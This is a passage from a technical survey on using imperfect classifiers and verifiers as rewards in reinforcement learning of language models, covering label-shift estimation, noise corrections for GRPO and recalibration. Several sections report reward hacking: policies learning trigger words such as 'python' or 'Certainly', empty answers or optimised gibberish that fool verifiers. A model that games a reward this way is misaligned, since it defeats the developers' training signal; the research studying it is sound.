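Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained small classifiers on the internal states of ten language models to separate true statements from false ones. To test the classifiers on unfamiliar text, they added typos, rearranged the word order, or translated the statements into French or Spanish, and used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the result was. On the simplest dataset, the classifiers for one Llama model ranked a random true statement above a random false one at least 96% of the time before any changes, but did steadily worse as perplexity rose.

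Haller and colleagues trained new classifiers on each altered version, so failure to transfer doesn't fully explain the decline. The language model's representation of unusual text also separated true text from false text less clearly. Retraining only the final layer of a classifier on unusual text might therefore recover only part of its accuracy.

When context is missing, the text has a true label, but nobody can determine it from the text alone. For example, "Customers enjoy the new system" may be true of one system and false of another. A developer can cause this problem by giving the classifier a continuation without its prompt, or by cutting off every answer after a fixed number of tokens. Adding the prompt or allowing longer answers then helps more than any adjustment to the score.

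Some texts have no correct label. An opinion, a question or a string of insults, for example, is neither true nor false. Q(c|y) is undefined for these texts, so neither covariate shift nor label shift describes the problem. If they make up a large part of the policy's output, the base rate isn't well defined either, although a formula for estimating it will still return a number.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, used statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," to test classifiers that read the internal states of 16 language models. Classifiers trained only on true and false statements often confidently labeled these true or false, even with an added procedure that let them abstain. These labels can't all be explained by counting claims about nonexistent cities as false, because the classifiers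 were also confident at words like "the" and "city", before the sentence contained a claim. Classifiers with a third class, trained on examples of invented statements, did much better.

### A comparison of rewards for false statements

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, compared a classifier trained on an existing corpus with one trained on a model's own output. They wanted to find prompts that make GPT-3 generate false statements. The policy, a version of GPT-2, wrote prompts for GPT-3 to complete, and a classifier scored each completion. The reward was the classifier's logit for "false", plus a bonus for varied prompts.

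For the off-the-shelf option, Casper and colleagues trained a classifier on CREAK, an existing corpus of about 11,500 claims labelled true or false. For the alternative, they trained one on 20,000 statements from GPT-3, which they paid people to label as true or false by common knowledge. The labellers could also choose "neither" for opinions and for statements that were vague, ungrammatical, lacking context or not widely known. They labelled 60% of the statements true, 22% false and 18% neither. Casper and colleagues also trained a third classifier on the same statements, with labels from ChatGPT instead of people.

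| | CREAK | GPT-3 statements, human labels | GPT-3 statements, ChatGPT labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on true statements | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| Accuracy on false statements | 75% | 44% | 63% |
| Accuracy on "neither" | no such class | 19% | 58% |
| Ordinary outputs called false | 61% | 30% | 17% |
| Outputs called false after training | 95% | 74% | 76% |
| Typical outputs after training | Toxic text and violent events | Politics, including misinformation topics | Toxic text and code-like nonsense |

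All three rewards rose, but only the classifier with human labels led to output that looked relevant. With the CREAK classifier, the completions showed no apparent tendency to be untrue, and most were not claims.

Even before training began, the CREAK classifier's 61% flag rate suggested that it was misjudging generated text. People called only 40% of the statements false or neither, so at least 21 of the 61 points must have come from statements they called true. The classifier therefore flagged at least 35% of those statements, compared with 22% of the true claims in its own corpus. A few of these flags may have been correct, since labelling by common knowledge counts some popular misconceptions as true.

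Label shift alone cannot explain the figures after training, just as it could not in the summarisation experiment by Roit and colleagues. If training had only made false statements more common, the share called false could not have exceeded the classifier's accuracy on false statements, even if every completion was false. That limit is 75% for the CREAK classifier and 44% for the one with human labels. The share called false was well above the limit for both classifiers, so both policies had found text that their classifier called false more often than it did ordinary false statements.

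This makes the human-labelled classifier's success less certain. The prompts it rewarded were mainly about Republicans, Democrats, Obama and Russia. None of the false statements in its training data mentioned Republicans, and there was only one each about Democrats, Obama and Russian politics. Casper and colleagues conclude that the classifier had generalised to political falsehoods. But if it had to generalise, political text was unlike this classifier's training data too, and a confident score on such text proves little. Casper and colleagues judged truthfulness by reading the completions, and did not label them to count how many were false. Several of the examples they print are too garbled to be true or false.

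It's also hard to say why this classifier did better than the CREAK one, because it had text from the right model, a third class, more examples and a different definition of falsehood. The ChatGPT-labelled classifier helps narrow this down. It had the same texts and three classes, but its policy still ended up producing nonsense, so text from the right model and a "neither" class were evidently not enough without good labels. ChatGPT agreed with the human labels on only 54% of the statements, and fewer than half of the statements it labelled false were also labelled false by people.

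A "neither" class also covers only the kinds of text in its training examples. Before labelling, Casper and colleagues removed the 15% of outputs that least resembled factual claims, along with any that didn't start with a capital letter or end with a full stop. This filtering made the labellers' work more useful, but it probably also removed most of the fragments and code-like strings that the classifier would later need to recognise.

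Choosing among the three classifiers by accuracy on held-out statements would have meant choosing the wrong one. The classifier trained on human labels was the least accurate on false statements, but it was tested on GPT-3's output against human judgments. This was a harder test than using the CREAK classifier's own corpus or comparing the ChatGPT-labelled classifier with ChatGPT's labels.

### Reward models on shifted text

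Reward models trained on comparisons have similar trouble. In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a model that picks the better of two summaries. The model was trained on English text, and they translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The table gives the averages.

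| Original text | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar summaries harmed performance more than unfamiliar prompts did. For reinforcement learning, this is worse than the reverse would be, because training changes the policy's answers but not the prompts.

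LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words in the summaries at random. With a few changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell as well, and calibration ended up better than on the original text. But a well-calibrated model can still be useless as a reward. The result may depend on comparing two texts, because if garbling lowers or raises both summaries' scores by the same amount, the change cancels. It doesn't cancel for a classifier that scores one text at a time, and the one that Shen and colleagues tested was almost always confident.

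Newer reward models are still sensitive to wording. *reWordBench* (2025) found that all the top models on a standard benchmark were brittle to small changes in wording that preserved the meaning or the correct ranking. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two designs trained on the same data. One computes the reward with an added layer that reads a language model's internal state, as most classifiers do. The other computes it from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. This second design relied more on the exact words. The added-layer design was usually more accurate on paraphrased or translated answers, but not when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

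Some rewards still work on the policy's new text. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the judge scored answers that were not in its calibration data, and the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout 100 training steps.

### Checks that need no training run

A developer can find many of these problems by drawing a few hundred texts from the reference policy and having people label them. The simplest check is to compare the share of texts the classifier labels positive with the share people label positive. For the CREAK classifier, these were 61% and 22%. A random sample of 100 labelled texts would put the human figure within about 8 points of its true value, which is more than enough to reveal a 39-point gap. The detector in the experiment by Shen and colleagues would also have failed this check, because it gave a near-certain "machine" score to nearly 80%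 of the test texts when only half were machine-written.

Random sampling is inefficient when the label is rare, because at a 1% base rate, 100 texts contain about one positive. The developer can oversample high-scoring texts and reweight the results, as Welbl and colleagues did for toxicity.

A classifier can call about the same share of texts false as people do and still be wrong about individual texts. The ChatGPT-labelled classifier called 17% of ordinary outputs false, fairly close to the human figure of 22%, yet it failed as a reward. Disagreement over individual texts can explain this. ChatGPT itself called 14% of the statements false, but only 6% of the statements were called false by both ChatGPT and people. Comparing verdicts text by text would reveal such a disagreement and needs no extra labels.

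Peng and colleagues found that accuracy dropped on generated text for their four other datasets as well as for toxicity, and the drops ranged from 4 to 8 points. They had first trained GPT-2 further on each corpus to make its output more similar to that corpus, so accuracy might drop more on text from a policy without this training. Their samples had only 100 to 400 sentences, and with 100 sentences the margin of error is about as large as the drop.

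Labellers also need a way to say that a text lacks context or that the label doesn't apply, because a choice between only true and false will hide the problem the developer is looking for. The developer can then check how the classifier scored the texts labellers marked this way. Training will tend to make these texts rarer if most of them got a low reward, but may make them much more common if even a few got a very high one.

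A developer can also score several thousand outputs and read the top 50, because these come closest to what the policy will learn to write. For example, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long, step-by-step mathematics answer that was wrong and ignored the required format, yet scored higher than 99.8% of all the answers. If the reward is the logit, comparing the top answers to the same prompt is even more informative, because only reward differences within a prompt affect the optimal policy.

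A developer can also write odd inputs by hand, such as an empty answer, a question, half a sentence, a repeated phrase, a line of code, or a string of insults. The failures that Casper and colleagues found suggest most of these. The classifier should give a high reward only to inputs that deserve one.

Automatic detection of unfamiliar text is less dependable. LeVine and colleagues tried a measure based on the size of the reward model's raw scores. It rated a translated pair of summaries as more unusual than an English pair only 73% of the time (chance is 50%). Perplexity doesn't depend on the classifier, but a policy that repeats itself can produce text that has very low perplexity and looks nothing like the classifier's training data.

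All these checks cover only text that the reference policy or the developer has already produced. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that a top-ranked reward model can give random tokens low scores and still score gibberish found by optimisation above good answers. So a low score for random nonsense doesn't rule out high-scoring nonsense that reinforcement learning could find.

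## Corrections that assume fixed error rates

Labelling new output after every round of training is slow and expensive. Some corrections avoid this by measuring the classifier's TPR and FPR once, on text that already has labels, and assuming that both rates stay the same on new text. Statisticians devised these corrections to estimate the base rate of an unlabelled collection and to learn from labels that are sometimes wrong. Both uses rely on the same formula, but training a policy on the classifier's predictions violates its main assumption.

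### Estimating the base rate from verdicts

Lipton and colleagues call their method *black box shift estimation* because it uses only a classifier's predictions, not its internal workings. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled comments that the classifier did not train on, 100 of them toxic. The classifier flags 76 of the toxic comments and 9 of the harmless ones. The developer also has a large batch of new, unlabelled comments, and proceeds as follows.

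1. Write the counts for the labelled comments as shares of the total: 0.076 toxic and flagged, 0.009 harmless and flagged, 0.024 toxic and passed, 0.891 harmless and passed. These four numbers form the confusion matrix C.
2. Run the classifier on the new comments. Say it flags 2.5% of them and passes 97.5%.
3. Find the class weights w₁ (toxic) and w₀ (harmless) that make the labelled comments reproduce those shares: 0.076·w₁ + 0.009·w₀ = 0.025 and 0.024·w₁ + 0.891·w₀ = 0.975. In matrix form, w = C⁻¹μ, where μ holds the two shares from step 2.
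4. The solution is w₁ = 0.2 and w₀ = 1.089. Toxic comments are a fifth as common as before, so the new base rate is 2%.
5. Retrain the classifier with each toxic comment counting 0.2 times and each harmless one 1.089 times, or leave it alone and add log(w₁/w₀) = −1.69 to its logits.

With two classes, the algebra reduces to one line. If a share q of the new texts is positive, the classifier accepts a share a = TPR·q + FPR·(1 − q) as positive. Solving for q gives

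q = (a − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Here that is (0.025 − 0.01)/(0.76 − 0.01) = 0.02.

The method can work even if the classifier is biased, uncalibrated or often wrong. It needs label shift, labelled examples of every class that occurs in the new text, and a TPR that differs from the FPR. Under those conditions, Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the truth as both samples grow. If TPR and FPR are close, the formula divides by a small number and magnifies sampling errors. The estimate is also sensitive to sampling error when the base rate is low. In the example, the FPR comes from only nine false alarms, and another sample of 900 harmless comments could easily have produced 5 or 14, which would have changed the estimate to 2.6% or 1.3% respectively.

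By the same reasoning, the share of flagged texts changes under label shift if and only if the base rate does, so a standard statistical test on the classifier's outputs can detect a change without any new labels. But the test can't distinguish label shift from any other change that alters the flagged share.

### Estimating it from scores

Verdicts discard information, since a comment that scores 0.51 counts the same as one that scores 0.99. Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that keeps the scores. It starts with the original base rate as its estimate. It then corrects each new text's score for that estimate, averages the corrected scores, and uses the average as the next estimate, repeating these steps until the estimate stabilises. This expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm finds the base rate that makes the observed scores most likely.

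EM treats the classifier's scores as true probabilities, so it needs them to be calibrated. Suppose the two classes are equally common in the labelled data, and a classifier is right 80% of the time in each class but always reports 90% confidence. If 20% of new texts are positive, it labels 32% of them positive. EM then estimates that 27.5% are positive, because a classifier that was right 90% of the time in each class would label 32% positive at that base rate. Black box shift estimation gives the correct 20%, since it measures the error rates directly. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) analyses a classifier of this kind and shows that EM's error is proportional to the size of the shift and to the gap in calibration.

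EM usually does better than black box shift estimation when its scores are calibrated. On synthetic data and two image datasets, Garg and colleagues found that EM's mean squared error could be 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. When they calibrated EM's scores using only the confusion matrix, the two methods performed about equally. They conclude that EM's advantage comes from the finer detail in the scores, not from its objective.

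### Where the estimates hold

Neither method works on text from a policy that has trained on the classifier's outputs. In the earlier example, training with β = 0.5 raised the share of good answers from 30% to 61.5%, and the classifier then accepted 76.9% of all answers. With the classifier's original TPR of 0.80 and FPR of 0.10, the formula estimates the share of good answers as (0.7685 − 0.10)/0.70, or 95.5%. The raw acceptance rate is 15 percentage points too high, and the corrected figure is 34 points too high. The formula assumes that the classifier still accepts 10% of bad answers, but it now accepts 45%.

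When β is below about 0.46, the estimate exceeds 100%, and it approaches 129% as β approaches 0. A developer who sees an impossible estimate can at least tell that the assumption is false. EM hides this sign of the problem because it searches only among possible base rates and stops at 100%.

EM also fails in this example, because it changes an estimate that was already correct. Suppose its scores are calibrated on the reference policy's answers, so that accepted answers score 0.77 and rejected ones 0.09. The first pass averages the uncorrected scores and gets 61.5%, which is exactly right because the scores are still calibrated after training. The second pass corrects them unnecessarily and gives 77%, and later passes climb to 95.5%.

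The formula is sound when something other than the classifier's own reward changes the text. Suppose a developer measures the classifier's error rates on a prompt set that is half easy (90% of answers are good) and half hard (10% are good), then switches to a set that is 80% hard before any training. The acceptance rate falls from 45% to 28.2%, and the formula correctly gives 26% good answers. The formula can also help monitor a policy whose reward comes from an accurate answer key, since that reward ideally changes only the balance between good and bad answers.

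Both uses assume that the classifier's error rates are the same on easy and hard prompts, which is often untrue. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checkers used as rewards. One checker that worked without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. A developer using such a checker would need separate error rates for each level of difficulty.

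### Pass/fail rewards as a noisy channel

Researchers who train models on mathematics and code face the same errors in their reward. That reward is a pass/fail verdict from a *verifier*, such as a program that compares an answer with a key or runs tests on code. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the key lists 1/3. Different kinds of verifier make different errors. Gupta and Joshi report that, on one standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

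Cai and colleagues treat the verifier as a noisy channel. The true label c goes in and a verdict r comes out, and the chance of an error depends only on c. The average verdict is then

E[r | c] = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·c.

Subtracting a group's mean reward removes the constant FPR and leaves the true label multiplied by TPR − FPR, known as Youden's index. With a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, good answers receive on average 0.70 more reward than bad ones, compared with 1 more from a perfect verifier. The average training signal therefore points in the right direction but is 70% as strong.

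*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the case where GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Errors increase that standard deviation on prompts where nearly all answers are bad, so the division shrinks the signal further. With the same error rates, a prompt with 30% good answers keeps 69% of the clean signal, while one with 2% good answers keeps 31%.

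The channel describes a verifier that makes a fresh random error each time it scores an answer. An off-the-shelf classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors are persistent, which greatly changes the optimal policy. If errors are random, every good answer receives an average reward of 0.80 and every bad one 0.10, so no kind of bad answer scores higher on average than another. If errors are persistent, a tenth of the bad answers always receive a reward of 1, and the policy can write more of those.

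### Backward and forward correction

The *backward correction* turns the average verdict back into the true label:

r̂ = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the running example, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.90/0.70 = 1.286 and a rejected one gets −0.10/0.70 = −0.143. Good answers average 0.80 × 1.286 − 0.20 × 0.143 = 1, and bad ones average 0. The average of r̂ over a batch equals the black box estimate of the base rate, so it is wrong on the same texts.

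The correction also becomes noisier as Youden's index shrinks. With an FPR of 0.4 and a TPR of 0.5, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 6 and a rejected one gets −4. Rewards for good answers still average 1, but each one is 5 above or below that average.

The backward correction multiplies the verdict by one constant and adds another. Applying it before normalisation therefore has no effect in standard GRPO. Dr. GRPO keeps the multiplier, so advantages grow by a factor of 1/0.70. In the KL-regularised objective, this scaling is equivalent to keeping the raw verdict and lowering β from 0.5 to 0.35.

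The *forward correction* needs only the false negative rate, 1 − TPR. It replaces the reward with a weight of 1 − TPR for an accepted answer and −TPR for a rejected one, here +0.2 and −0.8. Good answers get an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and bad ones get 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.70. Training therefore pushes bad answers down and on average leaves good ones alone. The FPR affects the size of the push but not its direction, as long as it is lower than the TPR. These weights equal the verdict minus the TPR, so subtracting the group's mean later would cancel the correction too.

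For this reason, Cai and colleagues apply both corrections after group normalisation. A developer can estimate the false negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a second, small verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a test score from 20.4 to 31.2 when false negatives depended on an answer's format. With real verifiers, the two corrections scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a rule-based reward.

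The backward correction helps much less when errors are persistent. The shares below are for the optimal policy in the 30% example.

| Reward | Good answers, β = 0.5 | Limit as β → 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True label | 76.0% | 100% |
| Verdict with random errors | 63.5% | 100% |
| Same, with backward correction | 76.0% | 100% |
| Verdict with persistent errors | 61.5% | 77.4% |
| Same, with backward correction | 69.6% | 77.4% |

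The correction recovers the result of a perfect verifier when errors are random, but when they are persistent, it has the same effect as a smaller β and moves the policy toward the ceiling set by the classifier's precision.

### A version for full GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues correct the rewards, then divide by an estimate of what their standard deviation would be without errors. They get this estimate by taking the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part that random flips would add. To estimate the error rates, they set aside a fifth of GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, and made wrong answers by altering numbers in correct ones. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than these, in which case the true FPR was higher than their estimate.

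Under Dr. GRPO, the correction raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 52.5% to 59.2% with the off-the-shelf reward model AceMath-7B-RM, and from 64.0% to 68.5% with another reward model. A small Qwen model gained a little over 2 points with each reward model.

The results under full GRPO make these gains harder to trust. In one variant, El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the reward and then divided by the ordinary standard deviation of the corrected rewards. By their own argument this is the same as no correction, yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. They interpret the fall as evidence that the correction needs the new divisor, but it more likely reflects variation between runs. With the new divisor, accuracy reached 79.1% and 75.2%, gains of less than 3 points over no correction.

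The Dr. GRPO comparison also lacks a run with a smaller β and no correction. In a test with artificial errors, the Llama model reached 71.0% with corrected rewards and 65.7% with perfectly accurate ones. A correction can't make rewards more accurate than that, so the larger scale of the corrected rewards probably helped by itself.

### Whether random errors only slow training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that random errors change how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up. They treat GRPO as natural selection among types of answer. In the simplest case, the share b of bad answers changes at the rate

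−η·[(TPR − FPR)/σ]·[b(1 − b)]²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. If the TPR is higher than the FPR, bad answers die out. If the two are equal, nothing changes on average, and if the FPR is higher, bad answers take over.

They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems, with artificial errors in the verdicts and no KL penalty. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. Each result below is an average over five runs of 1,410 steps.

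| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | TPR − FPR | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes where the formula predicts. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up, and Rad and colleagues don't claim either way.

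The two rows with an index of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say their theory supports this, but the convergence rates they cite imply the opposite, because errors eventually disappear faster when the verifier has no false negatives. GRPO's normalisation is a better explanation. When 13% of a prompt's answers are correct, the expected signal in a group of eight is about 25% stronger if the verifier's only errors are false negatives than if its only errors are false positives.

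A KL penalty changes the conclusion because training then stops where the reward and the penalty balance. A weaker reward signal leaves more bad answers at that point, and longer training would not remove them. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors always lower the final accuracy when there is a KL penalty. In the table of optimal policies, they lower it by 12.5 points at β = 0.5.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (ICML 2026) tested whether extra computation can make up for verifier errors. The experiment used Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K with false positives and false negatives added at controlled rates, and varied the number of answers per prompt. The gap in validation accuracy persisted even with much more computation. More answers per prompt make each update less noisy but leave its average strength about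 the same, so this is a weaker test of Rad and colleagues' claim than much longer training would be. Still, the result shows that developers can't count on more answers per prompt to compensate for a poor verifier.

Other experiments disagree about how much random error a policy can tolerate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner and colleagues, 2026) found that the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of a clean run when every reward in up to 15% of groups was flipped. But Gupta and Joshi report a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points from flipping the rewards of 10% of individual answers. They also describe work by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards on 40% of questions and still got a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 72.0% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when they flipped only 30%, although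 the TPR was still 0.4 above the FPR.

Results from Qwen models on that test need particular caution. With random rewards, a related Qwen model gained 21.4 points on it, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards, while Llama models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen many of the problems before. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

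### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on what the answer contains. The policies added and subtracted decimal numbers, so the true label was always available. Training ran for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers per question. The table gives the share of correct test answers.

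| Verifier's error | Qwen3, 1.7B parameters | OLMo3, 7B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects a common way of formatting formulas | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
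| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did little harm, because the policy learned to avoid whatever the verifier rejected. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. Systematic false positives did much more harm. With the verifier that accepted near misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so the policy had no training signal left.

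Youden's index does not predict the collapse in the last row. That verifier accepts every correct answer, so its TPR is 1 and the index cannot fall below zero. Rad and colleagues' formula predicts that the policy will improve, because it assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of passing. Here one kind of wrong answer always passes, and the policy learned to produce it.

The two trigger words had different effects because they accompanied different behavior. A policy that uses "Certainly" usually goes on to do the arithmetic correctly, while one that mentions Python writes code it cannot run and makes up the output. To measure this, Egashira and colleagues calculated how much better or worse than average, judged by the true label, answers containing a given phrase were before training. They then trained separate policies with 51 different three-word triggers. Common phrases associated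 with worse answers led to collapse, and those associated with better answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases associated with worse answers mostly disappeared and did no harm.

A verifier's initial error rate did not reliably predict how good the final policy would be. Egashira and colleagues tested verifiers that accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. These verifiers made fewer errors at first than one that accepted both, but the policies trained with them ended up worse. The trigger's reliability also mattered. When "python" worked only half the time, the policy no longer exploited it and learned almost normally.

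Occasionally using a perfect verifier helped in some cases. Using it every tenth step was enough to delay learning where it would otherwise have plateaued, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Policies also find triggers that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language model as the judge in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. In one comparison, verifiers that classify an answer directly held up better than judges that write out their reasoning, which is mildly encouraging for off-the-shelf classifiers. Nobody has tested the backward or forward correction against errors that a policy can exploit.

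### Wrong answer keys and incomplete tests

Some persistent errors are specific to particular questions. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct answers in the answer key with a model's wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered scores on five mathematics tests by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of it was. Zhu and Kang criticise earlier work for flipping rewards at random, although real checkers apply fixed rules, and for using "wrong" labels that were sometimes right.

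The forward correction did not help here, even with the true error rates, because those rates are averages over questions with correct keys and questions with wrong ones, and they describe neither kind. When the key is wrong, the TPR is zero and the FPR is not, so the reward favors wrong answers, while a question with a correct key needs no correction. Zhu and Kang also found that adjusting how GRPO clips its updates, or which groups it samples, did no better than plain GRPO, and that only rechecking the labels fixed the problem.

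Incomplete tests for code do less damage, at least in small models. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a preregistered comparison of two rewards for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Some runs rewarded the model for passing the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and others for passing a separate set of about 105 generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training problems, five random seeds and 400 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty.

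The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but models trained with them did almost as well on held-out problems as models trained with the larger set. The latter solved 0.20 points more, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. That is well within the 1.5 points Zhang had set as the largest acceptable gap, and two other model families also stayed within this margin. But training improved the models by only 2 to 3 points on held-out MBPP problems and less than 2 on a second set, so a gap at the top of the interval would be about a third of the total gain. The larger set of tests also makes mistakes. Zhang audited the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed it and found that only 48% were clearly wrong.

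The policy did not learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests stayed flat during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. This is probably why Zhang found so little harm where Egashira and colleagues found collapse. A wrong program that passes three weak tests earns a reward on one problem, while the word "python" earned one on every question. Text classifiers often make errors that, like the "python" error, recur whatever the prompt, such as overreacting to swear words when scoring toxicity or accepting any copied sentence as factual.

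Zhang's error rates also varied far too much between problems for a single correction to work. On the 77 training problems with known leaks, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the larger set of tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Sampling 16 programs per problem from the untrained model was enough to predict where most of these errors would occur. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems would remove about half of these errors.

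## Recalibrating the score on labelled model outputs

A developer who can get labels for some of a model's outputs need not assume that the classifier's error rates stay fixed. *Recalibration* uses these labels to estimate how often texts with a given score are truly positive, and replaces each score with that frequency. This suits reinforcement learning better than a correction based on the true and false positive rates, because both rates rise under the ideal optimum, while the relation between score and true label stays the same for each prompt. But recalibration doesn't change the classifier itself, so it can't make the classifier recognise anything new.

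### Fitting a curve to the scores

The standard methods all start from a set of texts that the classifier did not train on, each with a logit z and a true label c. Platt (1999) proposed fitting a sigmoid to the outputs of support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose outputs are not probabilities. The recalibrated score is

s′ = σ(a·z + b),

where σ is the sigmoid function, and a and b are the numbers that minimise the cross-entropy loss on the labelled texts. In this method, *Platt scaling*, b corrects a constant error in the logits, such as a wrong base rate, and a corrects logits that are too large or too small by a common factor.

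*Temperature scaling* fits only *a*, usually written as 1/*T*, and sets *b* to zero. A classifier whose logits are twice as large as they should be needs *T* = 2. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling often worked best for neural networks, but they assumed that the labelled texts and the new texts came from the same distribution. With two classes, a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature, so temperature scaling can't correct a wrong base rate and never changes a verdict at that threshold.

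Fitting a single temperature takes few labels, but a small sample can still give a poor fit. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the labelled set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every score into 0 or 1. A classifier that is right 97% of the time has a 22% chance of making no mistakes on 50 texts. They suggest keeping the temperature at 1 or above, so that the fit can never make the scores more confident.

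*Isotonic regression* fits the labels with the step function that never decreases as the score rises and has the smallest squared error, without assuming a formula for the curve. Suppose six labelled texts, in increasing order of score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth labels are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, and the fitted values are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. According to Wikipedia's article *Platt scaling*, which cites a 2005 comparison by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, isotonic regression works better than Platt scaling when there is enough data.

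None of these methods normally reverses the order of two texts. Platt scaling would do so only if a were negative, which happens when texts with higher scores are less often positive. Isotonic regression can create ties, as it did for the third and fourth texts, and when two answers to the same prompt tie, the reward doesn't train the policy to prefer either one.

With the logit as reward, Platt scaling changes little, because the intercept b cancels and the slope a has the same effect as a different β. Platt scaling matters more when the reward is a probability or a verdict. Isotonic regression can change even a logit reward, and its fitted values of 0 and 1 have infinite logits. Its curve is flat above the highest labelled score, so a policy gets no extra reward for exceeding that score, but the developer doesn't know how good the texts that exceed it are. Landesberg and Narayan flag a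 curve as unreliable if more than 5% of new scores fall outside the labelled range and the curve is flat at the edges.

A fit can change the ranking if it uses inputs besides the score. Landesberg and Narayan's preferred version also uses answer length, because language-model judges tend to overrate long answers. Adding length raised the share of policy pairs they ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%. Anyone using this version as a reward would need to recheck it whenever training made answers much longer or shorter than the labelled ones.

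### A calibrated judge as the reward

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy on a recalibrated score and measured its calibration throughout training. The score comes from a judge built by FuturixAI, where both of them work. The judge is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with an added layer trained to answer multiple-choice questions. Given a problem and an answer, but not the answer key, it returns a probability that the final answer is correct.

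They fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 labelled answers that four other models had written to mathematics problems. The fit gave a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, and they kept both fixed during training. They then trained the policy, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, for 100 steps on 5,584 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They used Dr. GRPO, which keeps the reward's scale, with the recalibrated probability as the reward.

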